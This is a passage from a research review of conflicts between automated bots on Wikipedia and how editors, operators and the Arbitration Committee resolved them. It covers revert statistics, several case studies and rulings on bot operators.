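A few well-chosen examples could show that the measure was unreliable but not how often it was wrong, so Geiger and Halfaker built a new dataset covering seven editions (English, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese) up to the end of 2016. They identified bots from accounts that had ever had a recorded bot flag and from lists maintained by editors, which also include old bots and bots that never had a flag. They found 924,945 reverts between bots, 561,936 of them on articles. In each language, these article reverts made up between 0.5% and 1% of bots' edits to articles.

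They first looked at how long each revert took. A revert after five minutes is more likely to reflect a conflict between bots than one after five years, when the community may have changed its mind. The median time to revert on articles was 62 days across the seven editions and 138 days on the English one. These long delays partly reflect the later cleanup of language links. In 2008 the median on English Wikipedia was only 26 days, close to the monthly pattern the Oxford team had found.

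They then counted how often the same two bots reverted each other on the same page. In 528,104 reverts (93.9%), the reverted bot never reverted back. Another 25,528 (4.5%) came from exchanges in which it reverted back once, and 8,304 (about 1.5%) came from longer exchanges.

Nearly half of the bot pairs in the Oxford study reverted each other, while few of the reverts in Geiger and Halfaker's study got a response. Both findings can be true because Tsvetkova's team counted across all articles, while Geiger and Halfaker counted page by page. Suppose one bot reverts another on a thousand articles, and the second bot reverts the first on one different article. The Oxford method counts them as a pair that revert each other, although none of the 1,001 reverts got a response on the page where it happened. Two busy bots that both repair redirects will probably produce this pattern eventually.

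Counting by page comes closer to what Wikipedians mean by an edit war, but it can miss a real conflict. For example, an operator could undo all of another bot's work out of spite, making thousands of reverts, and get no reverts in return because the other operator went to a noticeboard instead.

Geiger and Halfaker supplemented the counts by reading individual cases in context. They picked cases from the extremes and the middle of both distributions and added some they already knew about. They looked at the edit and its summary, the bots' approval requests, the relevant talk pages and the rules in force at the time. They call this approach trace ethnography because it depends on understanding the records as experienced members of the community do. They checked each other's interpretations and sometimes also asked other Wikipedians.

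The researchers could not read half a million reverts in this way, so they sorted the rest by edit summary, since a few words are often enough to identify a bot's task. They wrote more than 60 text patterns, each matching a kind of work they had already looked into. They checked a random sample of the edits that each pattern caught, read some of the unmatched edits, and wrote more patterns until few unmatched edits remained. Repairing double redirects and maintaining language links accounted for 95.8% of the reverts between bots on articles.

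This method has a weakness because an operator writes the edit summary in advance, and a faulty bot keeps using it. Geiger and Halfaker describe a bot that was deleting references while its summaries still said it was rescuing them. Its exchanges with another bot were long enough to stand out anyway, but a fault that led to only one revert per page would have been much easier to miss.

### From 4% to 0.5%

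Geiger and Halfaker estimate that "no more than 4%" of the reverts between bots on articles were conflicts. This figure, the more cautious of their two estimates, treats a revert as a possible conflict unless they had a reason to call it routine. It therefore includes the conflicts they identified, other edits with "revert" in the summary, and everything they could not classify. These make up 3.5% of the reverts, which they round up.

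That upper limit is for all seven editions combined. For Spanish Wikipedia alone, the same three categories add up to 6.3%, mainly because the researchers could not classify many of its reverts.

For the narrower estimate, they kept only reverts that happened within 180 days and belonged to a series in which the same two bots reverted each other more than once on a page. (The paper's text describes the time limit the wrong way round, but the caption of its table has it right.) The categories in that table add up to 30,642 reverts. Geiger and Halfaker set aside 27,635 of these as routine, which left 3,007:

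| Kind of revert | English | Other six editions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a conflict they had identified | 1,722 | 10 | 1,732 |
| Other edits with "revert" in the summary | 168 | 145 | 313 |
| Unclassified | 355 | 607 | 962 |
| Total | 2,245 | 762 | 3,007 |

Dividing 3,007 by 561,936 gives about 0.5%. Counting all 30,642 as conflicts, without sorting them by edit summary, would still give only about 5.5%. It is therefore fairly safe to say that most reverts between bots are not conflicts, but the 0.5% figure depends heavily on what the researchers accepted as routine.

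Geiger and Halfaker's most debatable decision was to set aside about 16,500 reverts involving language links, where Tsvetkova's team had found most of the disagreement. Her team suspected that language editions had slightly different naming rules, which would give their bots conflicting instructions. Geiger and Halfaker argue that the bots were following people's decisions to rename articles, as with double redirects. They explain this much more briefly than the redirect case, and checking samples of edits can confirm that a bot was updating language links but not that the bots agreed about them. Even if all of those reverts were conflicts, the narrower estimate would stay below 4%.

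Percentages of this kind also depend on how much routine work bots do. A large cleanup makes conflict look rarer even if no dispute is settled. On English Wikipedia's articles, reverts between bots rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, then fell to 13,245 in 2016. (Addbot's 146,614 is higher than the 2013 figure, presumably because it also includes pages other than articles.) The narrower estimate for English Wikipedia alone is 0.9%, and leaving 2013 out of the total would raise it to 1.5% at most.

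Even with these adjustments, the figures don't show widespread conflict between bots on Wikipedia. If reverts between bots were 1% of bots' edits, and 4% of those reverts were conflicts, then roughly one bot edit in 2,500 would be part of a conflict with another bot. But the number of reverts is a poor measure of how much trouble a bot causes people. For example, the long dispute over Mathbot's links appears in these figures only as some reverts on a few index pages.

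### Were the conflicts resolved?

Among all the cases Geiger and Halfaker examined that showed some semblance of conflict between bots, they found none that Wikipedians had not already identified and resolved. They think whether conflicts get resolved is a better measure of an organisation's health than whether they occur at all, because any group that lets many people write bots will have some. They add that resolution took a long time in rare cases, but that people generally noticed and fixed the most intense edit wars quickly.

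This is encouraging, but it applies only to the cases the researchers examined, and there seem to have been few of those. They labelled only about half a dozen conflicts in their data. They also identified conflicts partly from talk-page discussions, which exist only if somebody noticed the problem. Conflicts that nobody noticed would have been harder for the researchers to find, and could still be among the 962 reverts they never classified. Their search gives good reason to think that neglected conflicts between bots were uncommon, but it doesn't show what proportion of conflicts people resolved.

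The sample also leaves out most of the ways people can disagree about a bot. Geiger and Halfaker looked for reverts of one bot by another, so they would not normally have found an editor who objected to a bot on its operator's talk page and gave up when nothing changed. They say they came across many conflicts among people about what bots should do, and that these can be intense and long-lasting, but they left them for future research. Their finding therefore doesn't show that Wikipedians resolve disputes about bots in general. The sample also misses cases where a bot undoes only part of another bot's edit, because both teams counted only exact restorations of an earlier version.

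The evidence from other languages is much more limited. English Wikipedia accounted for 44% of the reverts between bots on articles, but 1,722 of the 1,732 that Geiger and Halfaker traced to identified conflicts. It seems more likely that the two English speakers knew how to look for conflicts there than that bots clash more often there. They acknowledge that they could not investigate cases in other languages as deeply and had probably missed some.

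They also did not study any small editions. Tsvetkova's team included smaller ones, such as the Hebrew, Czech and Persian Wikipedias, and found that reverts between bots were more evenly balanced there. Nobody can tell from the counts alone whether this is the redirect pattern again or real conflict on wikis with fewer people to notice it.

Both researchers were also insiders. Halfaker was a research scientist at the Wikimedia Foundation when the paper came out, Geiger had worked there earlier, and each had been a volunteer for more than ten years. That may well have inclined them to think the community was good at managing its bots. But they could hardly have understood the redirect case without that experience, and they disclosed their connections and published their code, data and samples of the edits they had classified. Critics can therefore check whether they put an edit in the wrong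 category, though it would be harder to check how they chose which cases to read closely.

Geiger and Halfaker also count a conflict as resolved even if it lasted for years. One such conflict, over the way Mathbot formatted its links, ran from April 2010 to October 2012, and people took more than two years to notice it. Slowness was a large part of what Tsvetkova's team complained about, and Geiger and Halfaker's own evidence partly supports the team's view that a quiet conflict can last for years before anyone deals with it. The two studies really disagree about how common conflict is, and Geiger and Halfaker have much the stronger argument there.

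### Later accounts

Two of the 2017 authors have since largely accepted the criticism. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on groups in which people and machines interact, with Wikipedia as one of four extended examples. They cite Geiger and Halfaker for the view that back-and-forth reverts between bots "rarely indicate direct opinion conflict". They write that such reverts either are routine, productive maintenance or reflect conflicts between the bots' human owners.

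They still describe bots' interactions as more reciprocal and balanced than people's, so they have kept the original measurements but reinterpreted them. Their view of how Wikipedia manages bots has changed even more. In 2017 they attributed the trouble to a lack of formal coordination, but in their 2024 review they cite Wikipedia as evidence that bots can be regulated successfully without sacrificing diversity or distributed development. Their short account doesn't mention that, as Geiger and Halfaker documented, bots can have clashing instructions because of a bug or an oversight even when their owners agree.

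The review contains no new count of reverts between bots. A small, later study, Newcomb and Mangane's *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, covers more recent edits and includes reverts by people as well as by bots. They carried it out as students on a 2021 summer research programme at the University of Minnesota. They sampled edits made by four active bots on English Wikipedia in the first three weeks of January 2019, starting with ten random edits by each and then taking further samples. They found malfunctions but no evidence of conflict between bots.

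Many of the reverts had nothing to do with disagreement. AvicBot mostly reverted itself, because updating its lists of pages sometimes returned a list to an earlier state. People often reverted AnomieBOT's edits to articles, but in 93% of those cases they undid a person's edit at the same time. Typically, someone made a poor edit, the bot tidied the references in that edit or added a date to a maintenance tag, and another editor then removed both edits.

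People had undone 429 of RonBot's edits, and in a sample of 20, Newcomb and Mangane attributed 90% to a malfunction. The bot was putting footballers in a category for players with no declared position, even though their articles already gave one. Editors reported the fault, and the operator appeared to be working on a repair two or three days later. The students also found a page on which Cyberbot I repeatedly undid people's changes until someone moved the page to avoid the bot. Neither of the 2017 estimates would include these cases, because the conflicts were between people and a bot.

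A study of four bots over three weeks cannot show how common conflict is now. The students also counted only reverts made within 24 hours, a method that would work for a visibly misbehaving bot but miss two bots that undo each other's work once a month.

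## Why are some disputes settled in days and others only after years?

In the English Wikipedia data that Geiger and Halfaker collected, no two bots reverted each other more than 41 times on any one article. AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II reached 41 in four days in July 2016. Mathbot and FrescoBot, a bot that tidies links, took two and a half years to do so. The researchers also describe a conflict from 2009 that ended almost as soon as it began.

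| | AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II | RussBot and Cydebot | Mathbot and FrescoBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | July 2016 | August 2009 | April 2010 to October 2012 |
| Cause | A bug in Cyberbot II | An administrator updated one bot's instructions but not the other's | Clashing rules for writing links |
| Reverts | 41 on one article, 396 on 15 articles | No published count | 41 |
| Pace | About ten a day on one article | Fast but brief | Fewer than two a month |
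| Who noticed | Several editors | RussBot's operator | Someone who raised it on a talk page |
| Repair | The operator switched the bot off and fixed the bug | RussBot's operator corrected a wiki page | The operator changed the bot |

### Three conflicts between bots

Cyberbot II had approval to find references with dead links and add a link to a saved copy at the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages. A bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, put the missing part back, and Cyberbot II deleted it again. The worst-affected article was about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and the bots also clashed 35 times on the article about the songwriter Rico Love and 31 times on the one about the broadcaster Dougie Vipond. After several editors complained, Cyberbot II's operator quickly switched it off, fixed the bug, restarted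 it and posted a short explanation.

While it was deleting references, Cyberbot II left the edit summary "Rescuing 1 sources. #IABot". Anyone skimming the page history would have taken this for useful work and would have seen the damage only by comparing versions of the article. AnomieBOT's repairs probably made the fault easier to spot, because they turned one bad edit per article into a long series of edits by the same two bots.

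The 2009 conflict began when editors decided to use the category name "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games" instead of the shorter "Super NES games". An administrator placed a template on a page that Cydebot reads, instructing it to move the articles. RussBot followed the category pages, where the longer name still redirected to the shorter one, so it moved all the articles back. Cydebot soon moved them again.

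RussBot's operator was monitoring the bot closely and noticed the problem. The operator removed the outdated redirect, then wrote to Cydebot's operator to suggest a change that would prevent a repeat. Both bots had run as programmed, so the immediate fix was an edit to a wiki page.

Mathbot and FrescoBot reversed each other's edits over something much smaller. A Wikipedia link can have two parts, the title of the page it leads to and the words that readers see. If the two are identical, an editor only needs to write the title once, but Mathbot always wrote it twice. FrescoBot removed the repetition every month or two, and Mathbot restored it at its next daily update. Readers saw the same link either way. Nobody noticed for more than two years, but the developer fixed the problem once someone brought it up on a talk page.

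### Time to notice and time to fix

Forty-one reverts in four days is about ten a day. The Mathbot conflict had the same number over 30 months, or about 1.4 a month, a rate more than 200 times lower. Geiger and Halfaker are inconsistent about whether 41 is the total or the number made by each bot. The total seems more likely for Mathbot, because 41 reverts in all would mean about 20 rounds of two, or one round every six weeks, which fits FrescoBot's schedule. If 41 is instead the number for each bot, both rates would double and the comparison would be unchanged.

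The conflicts differed in length almost entirely because people took much longer to notice some of them. Editors noticed Cyberbot II's fault within four days, and its operator responded in less time than that. People took more than two years to notice the Mathbot conflict, then resolved it in one talk-page discussion. Pressing operators to reply faster would barely have shortened that conflict.

Pace can't be the whole explanation, because the faster conflict also did more harm. Cyberbot II was damaging references in ordinary articles, while Mathbot and FrescoBot were changing code on index pages with no visible effect. The speed and the harm both made the Cyberbot II conflict easier to notice. The other conflict lasted for years, but this matters less because each bot made perhaps 20 unnecessary edits. A bot that slowly damaged articles would be more worrying if nothing repaired the damage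 and drew attention to it.

Slow conflicts may also be more common than they seem. In the conflicts that Geiger and Halfaker identified, most reverts came between a minute and a day after the edit they undid. Bots may usually clash this quickly, or researchers, like editors, may find fast conflicts more easily.

### What the quick repairs had in common

The three cases suggest that several conditions help people settle a conflict between bots promptly, most obviously that someone can see what the bots are doing. Bot edits are hidden from recent changes, so spotting a conflict depends on people who follow particular pages or on an operator who checks the bot's work. RussBot's operator found the problem without waiting for a complaint.

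People also need a record of what a bot did and why. An edit summary is sometimes enough on its own, though Cyberbot II's were wrong in the cases where they mattered. Geiger and Halfaker learned of another conflict only because an edit summary explained that the edit was undoing mass additions by a bot that was now blocked.

Editors can undo almost any edit, so nobody had to catch these mistakes before they happened. AnomieBOT could restore a reference within minutes, and the articles about games only needed their category changed again. But bots can undo edits just as easily, so two of them can keep reverting each other for years.

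In all three cases, someone could also reach an operator who could change or stop the bot. Operators often name bots after themselves, as Cyde did with Cydebot, so it's usually easy to see whom to ask. Some bots can be stopped without their operator. According to the user page for ClueBot NG, an anti-vandalism bot on Wikipedia, administrators can turn it off by changing a page to "False".

Finally, the operators in these conflicts wanted the same things. Nobody wanted to delete references or cared much whether a link repeated its title. Mathbot's developer fixed the format of its links soon after hearing about the problem, but the dispute over which pages Mathbot should link to took more than two months of discussion. The bot and its developer were the same in both cases, so the disagreement about aims probably explains most of the difference in time.

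A few cases can suggest these conditions but can't prove that any of them is necessary. Geiger and Halfaker found no unresolved conflict to compare with the resolved ones. The three bot conflicts differ mainly in visibility, so they are better evidence for its effect than for that of other conditions, such as reachable operators, which all three had. A dispute with a reachable but stubborn operator might be settled no faster than one with an operator who has disappeared.

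### How long requests for comment take

When people do disagree about aims, they may need a request for comment. In 2018, Jane Im, Amy Zhang and two colleagues published a study of how these discussions end. It covers disputes of every kind on English Wikipedia, and the researchers did not analyse bot disputes separately. Im (2018) released their dataset of 7,316 requests as *rfc.sql*, and Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (2019), reports the study at length.

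They found requests from 2011 to 2017 by looking for edits made by Legobot, the bot that lists open requests. They then checked whether each discussion had a formal closing statement and, if not, who had removed the notice marking it as open. This let them classify 7,087 requests:

| How the request ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An uninvolved editor closed it formally | 4,086 | 57.7% |
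| An editor removed the notice without a formal closing | 672 | 9.5% |
| Nobody ended it, and Legobot removed the notice | 2,329 | 32.9% |

About 42% of requests for comment never got a formal closing. MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* describes about a third of all requests as unresolved, which is probably too strong. According to Wikipedia's requests for comment FAQ, the result is usually clear to everyone involved, and editors should not waste other people's time by asking for an official summary. If the participants all saw the answer and left, the researchers' method would count the request as abandoned. Zhang acknowledges that the classification is an approximation.

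A formal closing doesn't always end the argument. Zhang mentions a list of 80 closings that editors had challenged, a quarter of which were eventually withdrawn, overturned, reverted or reopened. The list covers a tiny share of all requests, but two editors maintained most of it by hand and may have missed some challenges.

Formally closed requests took an average of 45.6 days from opening to closing. Nearly 17 of those days passed between the last comment and the written result. A few very slow discussions raise these averages. The first comment, for example, took more than 16 days on average, but half of the requests had one within four days.

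Some disputes stay open for months. In May 2024, Wikipedia's closure requests page listed a discussion about DC Comics that had opened 153 days earlier and still needed someone to close it. The editor who listed it called it "long past 'best before' date".

### Why nobody closes them

To find out why requests go unclosed, the researchers interviewed ten of the most frequent closers and read a random sample of 40 unclosed requests. In 22 of the 40, participants' comments about the discussion suggested why it was never closed. Fourteen involved a problem caused by the person who started the request, such as a vague question, biased wording or an attempt to recruit sympathetic editors. Four had descended into bickering. In another four, the answer was so obvious that nobody seemed to think a closing was necessary.

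The other 18 contained no such clue, but the interviews suggest what may have happened in some of them. Six of the ten closers said they might avoid a subject they didn't know enough about, and six mentioned discussions that were too complicated. One recalled a request they couldn't "make heads or tails of". Closers said they could spend several hours on their most complicated cases, sometimes over several days.

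Closers also worried about what would happen afterwards, since participants who dislike a result may follow them to their talk page to argue about it. One closer had settled a fight between two large factions, and people held it against them when they later applied for a role on Wikipedia. Two others avoided requests involving editors they got on badly with. These are good reasons for an unpaid volunteer to pick an easier discussion, but they leave the hardest disputes to the few people willing to take them on.

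Zhang told MIT News that there was "a shortage of people looking to close these discussions". The study found that the number of active closers had generally risen since 2011, so the shortage may be mainly of people willing to close difficult requests. Of the 759 people who had closed a request, 57% had done it only once, while the busiest had closed 352.

The researchers also trained statistical models to predict which requests would go stale. The best model was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% for guessing that every request would end properly. Requests with more comments and longer chains of replies were slightly less likely to end properly, and those with more experienced participants were more likely to. These correlations were weak, and they don't show that inviting experienced editors would keep a request from going stale, because those editors may prefer discussions that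 are already going well.

It's hard to say how well these findings apply to bots. Politics, government and law accounted for 2,650 requests between 2004 and 2017, while technical issues and templates accounted for only 381. A question about a bot may be easier to close than one about politics because it is often narrower and anyone can inspect the edits. But it could also need technical knowledge that few closers have. The dispute over which pages Mathbot should link to took longer than the average formally closed request, but that is only one case.

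### Faster and slower forums

Other forums can be much quicker, partly because they deal with simpler questions. The Signpost's *What is Wikipedia?* (2025) counted more than 6,000 threads on noticeboards and village pumps between January and mid-July 2025. Most were minor, such as a report of a vandal whom an administrator blocked at once. Only 921 exceeded 10,000 characters, roughly the length of a short story.

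The Signpost also listed the first and last comments it detected in threads of more than 50,000 characters. The median time between them was nine days for the 44 threads on the administrators' incidents noticeboard and 26 days for the 24 on the village pumps. The longer median for the village pumps makes sense because they host requests for comment, which are meant to stay open for weeks. These figures measure how long people kept talking rather than how long they took to agree, since a thread can stop because people are tired of it.

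Figures from the arbitration enforcement noticeboard, where administrators apply the Arbitration Committee's standing rules for especially contentious topics, come closer to measuring settlement. In *Analyzing commonalities of some contentious topics*, Barkeep49 (2025) examined 173 requests that administrators closed in 2024. They took a median of five days, and the longest took 30. The data didn't support Barkeep49's expectation that difficult cases would stand out by how long they stayed open or how many administrators took part. Administrators seemed to struggle mainly when they had to judge more than two editors at once. In two of the slow cases, it eventually helped to concentrate on one or two people and treat everyone else involved as a single group.

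If the same is true of bots, a complaint about one operator should be easier to settle than a dispute between two projects with many members each. But administrators at arbitration enforcement already have rules and powers from the committee, while editors discussing a bot may still have to agree on what the rule should be.

The committee itself has been much slower. *Arbitration Committee hearing fewer cases; longer decision times* (Lord Roem, 2011) found that cases closed in early 2008 took about 30 days on average, while those closed at the end of 2010 took between 70 and 80. The longest case in that period, about articles on Scientology, took 169 days. Over the same three years, the number of new cases fell from 11 in one month to one or two in most months. An arbitrator explained that administrators and the wider community were now settling many of the simpler disputes. The average may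 therefore have risen partly because the committee was left with the hardest cases. These figures are old, and they too cover disputes of all kinds.

All of these counts begin when a dispute reaches the forum, which may be long after it started. *I Beg to Differ* (2021), a study of disagreements on talk pages, notes that editors had to show recent, extensive discussion on the talk page before they could ask a volunteer to mediate. The rule spares mediators arguments that the editors could have settled themselves, but the editors may be worn out before anyone new arrives.

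## What happens when a bot works as intended and people object?

The operators who repaired their bots quickly were mostly fixing things that nobody wanted, such as deleted references. When a bot does what its operator intended, there is nothing to repair, so people who object have to persuade the operator or the wider community that it should behave differently. Some of these disputes led to conventions on Wikipedia about how bots should treat people, and others ended with operators losing the right to use automated tools.

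### HagermanBot and the unsigned comments

Wikipedians are supposed to sign their talk-page comments by typing four tildes, which the software turns into the writer's name and the time, but in 2006 many people didn't. Anyone could find out who wrote an unsigned comment by checking the page history, but this was tedious in a long discussion, so some editors added the missing names by hand. Geiger follows one of them, ZeroOne, in his chapter "The Lives of Bots" in Lovink and Tkacz's collection. One October morning ZeroOne labelled a 25-minute-old comment, and a couple of hours later he spent twenty minutes labelling eight more. He suggested a bot could do the job.

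Another editor, Hagerman, wrote one called HagermanBot, which started work on 3 December 2006 after a quick approval. It signed 790 comments on its first day and made just over 5,000 edits in the next five days.

Hagerman promptly fixed a few bugs, but other complaints were about the bot's normal behaviour. Some people found it embarrassing that the bot corrected them before they could add their own names. Others didn't want a bot editing messages that people had left on their talk pages, and Hagerman satisfied them. A third group didn't want it editing their own comments anywhere.

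One of these editors, Sensemaker, signed comments by typing a hyphen and the name. The bot didn't recognise this as a signature and added its own label, which Sensemaker usually removed. After about a dozen rounds in a few days, Sensemaker wrote to Hagerman, who agreed within ten minutes to exclude Sensemaker's comments and changed the code 15 minutes later. Another editor then persuaded Hagerman to change it back by pointing out that a typed name doesn't show when someone wrote a comment. The bot later signed Sensemaker's unsigned complaint about the reversal.

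Sensemaker then asked the Bot Approvals Group to require an opt-out. Administrators and other editors joined in and disagreed about who needed to win consensus. Hagerman's supporters said the community had already agreed to a guideline on signatures, so anyone who wanted to stop the bot should get the guideline changed. The critics replied that people had accepted occasional corrections by hand, sometimes days or weeks late, but had never agreed to a bot that enforced the guideline on everyone immediately. The critics had a good point, since hardly anyone had discussed the bot beforehand. Sensemaker also argued more simply that it was discourteous of Hagerman to force the bot on people who had expressly asked to be left out.

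On 6 December Rich Farmbrough, another bot operator, thought the supporters had read the guideline correctly, but suggested as a compromise that people could opt out by adding their names to a list. He described this as part of the idea that "bots are better behaved than people", which he thought necessary to avoid "botophobia". Hagerman agreed the next day, four days after the bot had started.

More objections arrived over the following weeks, and Hagerman answered many of them by pointing to the opt-out list. Geiger calls the list one of Hagerman's strongest allies, because angry editors could get what they wanted and lose interest in the debate. Critics who wanted the bot to sign only for people who asked didn't get their way. With the list in place, the community could avoid deciding whether a bot should enforce a guideline on everyone who hadn't complained.

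Avoiding that was probably sensible, because a few unsigned comments barely inconvenienced other readers and Hagerman could let individual people opt out without affecting anyone else. An opt-out would not have helped in the dispute over Mathbot's lists, because everyone was arguing about the same pages.

### From one list to a convention

About a week after Hagerman added the list, editors were arguing over PocKleanBot, which left messages for people whose articles needed cleaning up. Its operator had started it without approval, and the community promptly banned it. Farmbrough again suggested an opt-out, and this time he made one that any bot could use. This was the marker mentioned earlier, which is used to ask bots to stay off a page. On 18 December, HagermanBot became the first bot on record to obey it.

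Two days later, a member of the Bot Approvals Group approved another bot that leaves messages and asked its operator to make it respect the marker and to share the code. The operator wrote a 75-line function. Other programmers cut it to four lines and translated it into five programming languages, and the function eventually became a default part of the software that many operators use to build bots. When bots that deliver newsletters became popular in 2007, the group began refusing to approve any that people couldn't opt out of.

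### An opt-out with a condition

An opt-out is less useful if the bot can go ahead anyway. Uploaders who refused BetacommandBot's messages could still have their images deleted. The bot checked images that were not under a free licence, which Wikipedia allows only in limited circumstances and with proper documentation. If something was missing, the bot tagged the image and notified the uploader, who generally had seven days to fix the problem before an administrator could delete the image.

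In March 2008 someone asked the bot's operator, Betacommand, to let people opt out of its notices. He created an opt-out list, but told people that by signing it they would "lose the right to complain about the bots themselves". The Arbitration Committee's draft ruling, *Requests for arbitration/Betacommand 2/Proposed decision*, called this condition unreasonable, though it accepted his point that people who opted out might lose images without warning. It also recorded that in February he had used the bot to post about 50 notices on the talk page of someone who had criticised him, all about images unrelated to that person.

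Editors had already argued about Betacommand on a special page attached to the administrators' noticeboard. The committee closed its case in April. According to The Signpost, the committee instructed him to remain civil and keep the bot within policy, and urged him to answer good-faith questions. It also urged him to offer an opt-out without unnecessary conditions. A stronger version would have ordered him to make the bot obey Farmbrough's marker on people's talk pages, but shortly before the case closed it was one vote short of the seven it needed. One arbitrator opposed it because the marker was not yet policy and an order would make it look like policy. Another thought the community should decide.

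Editors discussed the question in May on the bot policy's talk page, now archived in *Bot policy/Archive 22*. A rewrite of the policy had required bots to let people opt out of messages on their talk pages. One editor thought this was obviously useful and nearly painless for operators, and said the idea had found support during the Betacommand case. Another preferred to require it for particular bots, partly because some older ones might be hard to change. This editor also objected to how the rule was made, and asked whether anyone would feel bound by a requirement that two people had added on an obscure page.

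Betacommand said that the marker was a very bad system that most operators would not follow. The rule's supporter replied that people didn't care how bots let them opt out, as long as there was a way. The discussion ended without agreement. According to Geiger, respecting the marker never became mandatory for all bots, but many operators had to explain to the Bot Approvals Group why theirs should be exempt.

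### Magioladitis and edits nobody could see

Yobot, the bot that replaced the codes for Greek letters, belonged to Magioladitis, an administrator and former member of the Bot Approvals Group. Administrators blocked the bot 19 times between March 2009 and January 2017, according to The Signpost's *Concluding 2016 and covering 2017's first two cases* (2017).

The complaint that reached the Arbitration Committee that January was about cosmetic edits, which change a page's code without changing anything a reader would notice. The bot policy lets a bot make them as part of a more substantial edit, but not on their own unless editors have agreed to an exception. Cosmetic edits don't harm an article, but each one adds a line to its history and can make it show up on the watchlist of everyone who follows it.

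The first ruling left most of the problem to the community. As GamerPro64 (2017) reported in *From March*, the committee encouraged editors to hold a request for comment on what counted as cosmetic. It stopped Magioladitis from making such edits with semi-automated tools, except to improve accessibility or where editors had agreed to a particular kind of edit. It also barred him from unblocking his own bot. By May, the request for comment had produced a new wording for the policy, so the community had answered the question about bots. The dispute about Magioladitis continued through several more venues:

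| When in 2017 | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June | Administrators' noticeboard | A ban on most discussion of the cosmetic-edit rule, after he had started five discussions about it and related fixes in nine days |
| June | His talk page | Two editors objected to a new series of edits; he stopped, then resumed |
| July | Administrators' incidents noticeboard | A two-month ban on automated and semi-automated editing from his main account |
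| 12 July | A single administrator | A two-day block for breaking the ban on discussion |
| 23 July to 4 September | Arbitration Committee | A second case |

The edits people objected to in June involved ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Wikipedia's software used to turn these into links automatically, and editors had agreed that bots could replace the links with a template. The Bot Approvals Group had approved two bots for this. Magioladitis wanted Yobot to do it too, while also making AutoWikiBrowser's "general fixes", a package of small corrections, many of them cosmetic. While he waited for approval, he started making the edits from his own account, apparently with the unapproved bot's code.

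The first objection came in less than an hour and a half. The bot's operator stopped it on 24 June, four minutes after a second editor complained, but started it again six days later. He knew that two other bots were already replacing the links. He told the editors who complained that he also wanted to make the general fixes, which the rules would not have let him make on their own. Two editors had asked him to stop, but he spoke of only one and didn't think one editor's request should be enough.

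Another administrator, BU Rob13, took the matter back to the committee, which voted 11 to 0 to hear it. On the case page, *Arbitration/Requests/Case/Magioladitis 2* (2017), Magioladitis argued that the edits were beneficial, the conflict had not affected readers, and general fixes had been normal for six years. He felt that BU Rob13 had pursued him personally, along with people he worked with and tasks he had approved as a member of the Bot Approvals Group. BU Rob13 replied that they always approached operators first, and that the community had agreed with them every time they questioned an approval.

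The arbitrators found unanimously that Magioladitis had failed to understand people's concerns and had continued after editors asked him to stop. They also found that he had got round the spirit of his ban on discussion by writing an "information page" that defined cosmetic edits. They banned him indefinitely from making purely cosmetic edits, unless the Bot Approvals Group specifically allowed them for his bot. They also banned him indefinitely from discussing the rule beyond a few practical questions. He could no longer use AutoWikiBrowser or make automated edits from his main account. The arbitrators voted 12 to 0 to remove his administrator status. In January 2020 the committee lifted the AutoWikiBrowser ban, with a year's probation.

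### Why the rulings fall on the operator

Yobot was still free to carry out approved tasks, even after 19 blocks. A ruling against the program would have been easy to evade, since Magioladitis had already shown that he could make the bot's edits from his own account. The arbitrators voted 13 to 0 to endorse the rule on bot-like editing, which also covers edits made by hand. They also held that anyone making many similar edits, at any speed, should stop and discuss them once others raise concerns.

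The committee also judges conduct, and only a person could correct most of what it objected to in both cases. A bot can't answer a question or recognise that the same proposal has failed several times. In the Betacommand case, the arbitrators wrote that operators have a "heightened responsibility to the community", as administrators do. An operator who repeatedly misuses automated tools or ignores concerns about them can therefore lose the right to use them.

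In 2012 the Arbitration Committee revoked the administrator status of Farmbrough, who had proposed the opt-out in 2006, and banned him from "any automation whatsoever". It said it would assume that any edit that reasonably appeared automated was automated. An operator can be careful by ordinary standards and still leave others with more work than they can reasonably do. A writer quoted by The Signpost in 2013 explained that only a fairly small fraction of Farmbrough's automated edits were wrong, but he made so many that the mistakes took up an enormous amount of the article maintainers' time.

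Under the wording of Farmbrough's ban, administrators did not have to prove that he had used a program, but it was hard to know what he was allowed to do. For example, find-and-replace in a text editor is arguably automation. According to The Signpost, another editor asked the committee soon after the ruling to change the restriction, calling it "overly broad and vague".

Rulings against people also depend on them changing their behaviour. Betacommand had lost his administrator status in an earlier case. On the talk page for the 2008 proposed decision, one editor called another warning useless and predicted a further case within months. In July 2009, seresin reported in *The Report on Lengthy Litigation* that the committee had voted to unban Betacommand under strict conditions. The 2008 ruling had not banned him, so the trouble evidently continued after it.

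### When a rule becomes part of the software

Claudia Müller-Birn, Leonhard Dobusch and James Herbsleb studied the German Wikipedia in *Work-to-Rule* (2013). They distinguished rules that people write down and discuss from rules built into software, and showed how a community gradually turns the first kind into the second. Their two cases were Xqbot and a feature that lets experienced editors check changes before most readers see them. Müller-Birn and her colleagues warned that a rule becomes harder to change once it is part of the software. Geiger and Halfaker's example of the German developer who took a bot beyond its approved task comes from this study.

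This warning fits AutoWikiBrowser's general fixes much better than it fits HagermanBot. Hagerman changed the bot's code within half an hour of a complaint, then changed it back. The general fixes were part of a program that many people used, and had been routine for years before the community reconsidered them. The Arbitration Committee had no direct authority over AutoWikiBrowser's developers, so it could only encourage them to listen to the criticism. Rules in widely shared software are probably the hardest to change, because no single operator controls them and many people have come to rely on them.

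This can also work in the community's favour. In 2008, editors couldn't agree to require bots to respect opt-outs, but the code for doing so was spreading through bot-building tools. New operators could get it without taking a position on the policy.

### Who finds it hardest to object

Sensemaker won an opt-out partly by knowing how to find the operator and where to go next. Many people affected by bots don't know these things. Geiger writes that operators have been frustrated to find users mistaking a bot's work for a feature of Wikipedia's software. Someone who makes that mistake has no reason to look for an operator or to think anyone could change what happened.

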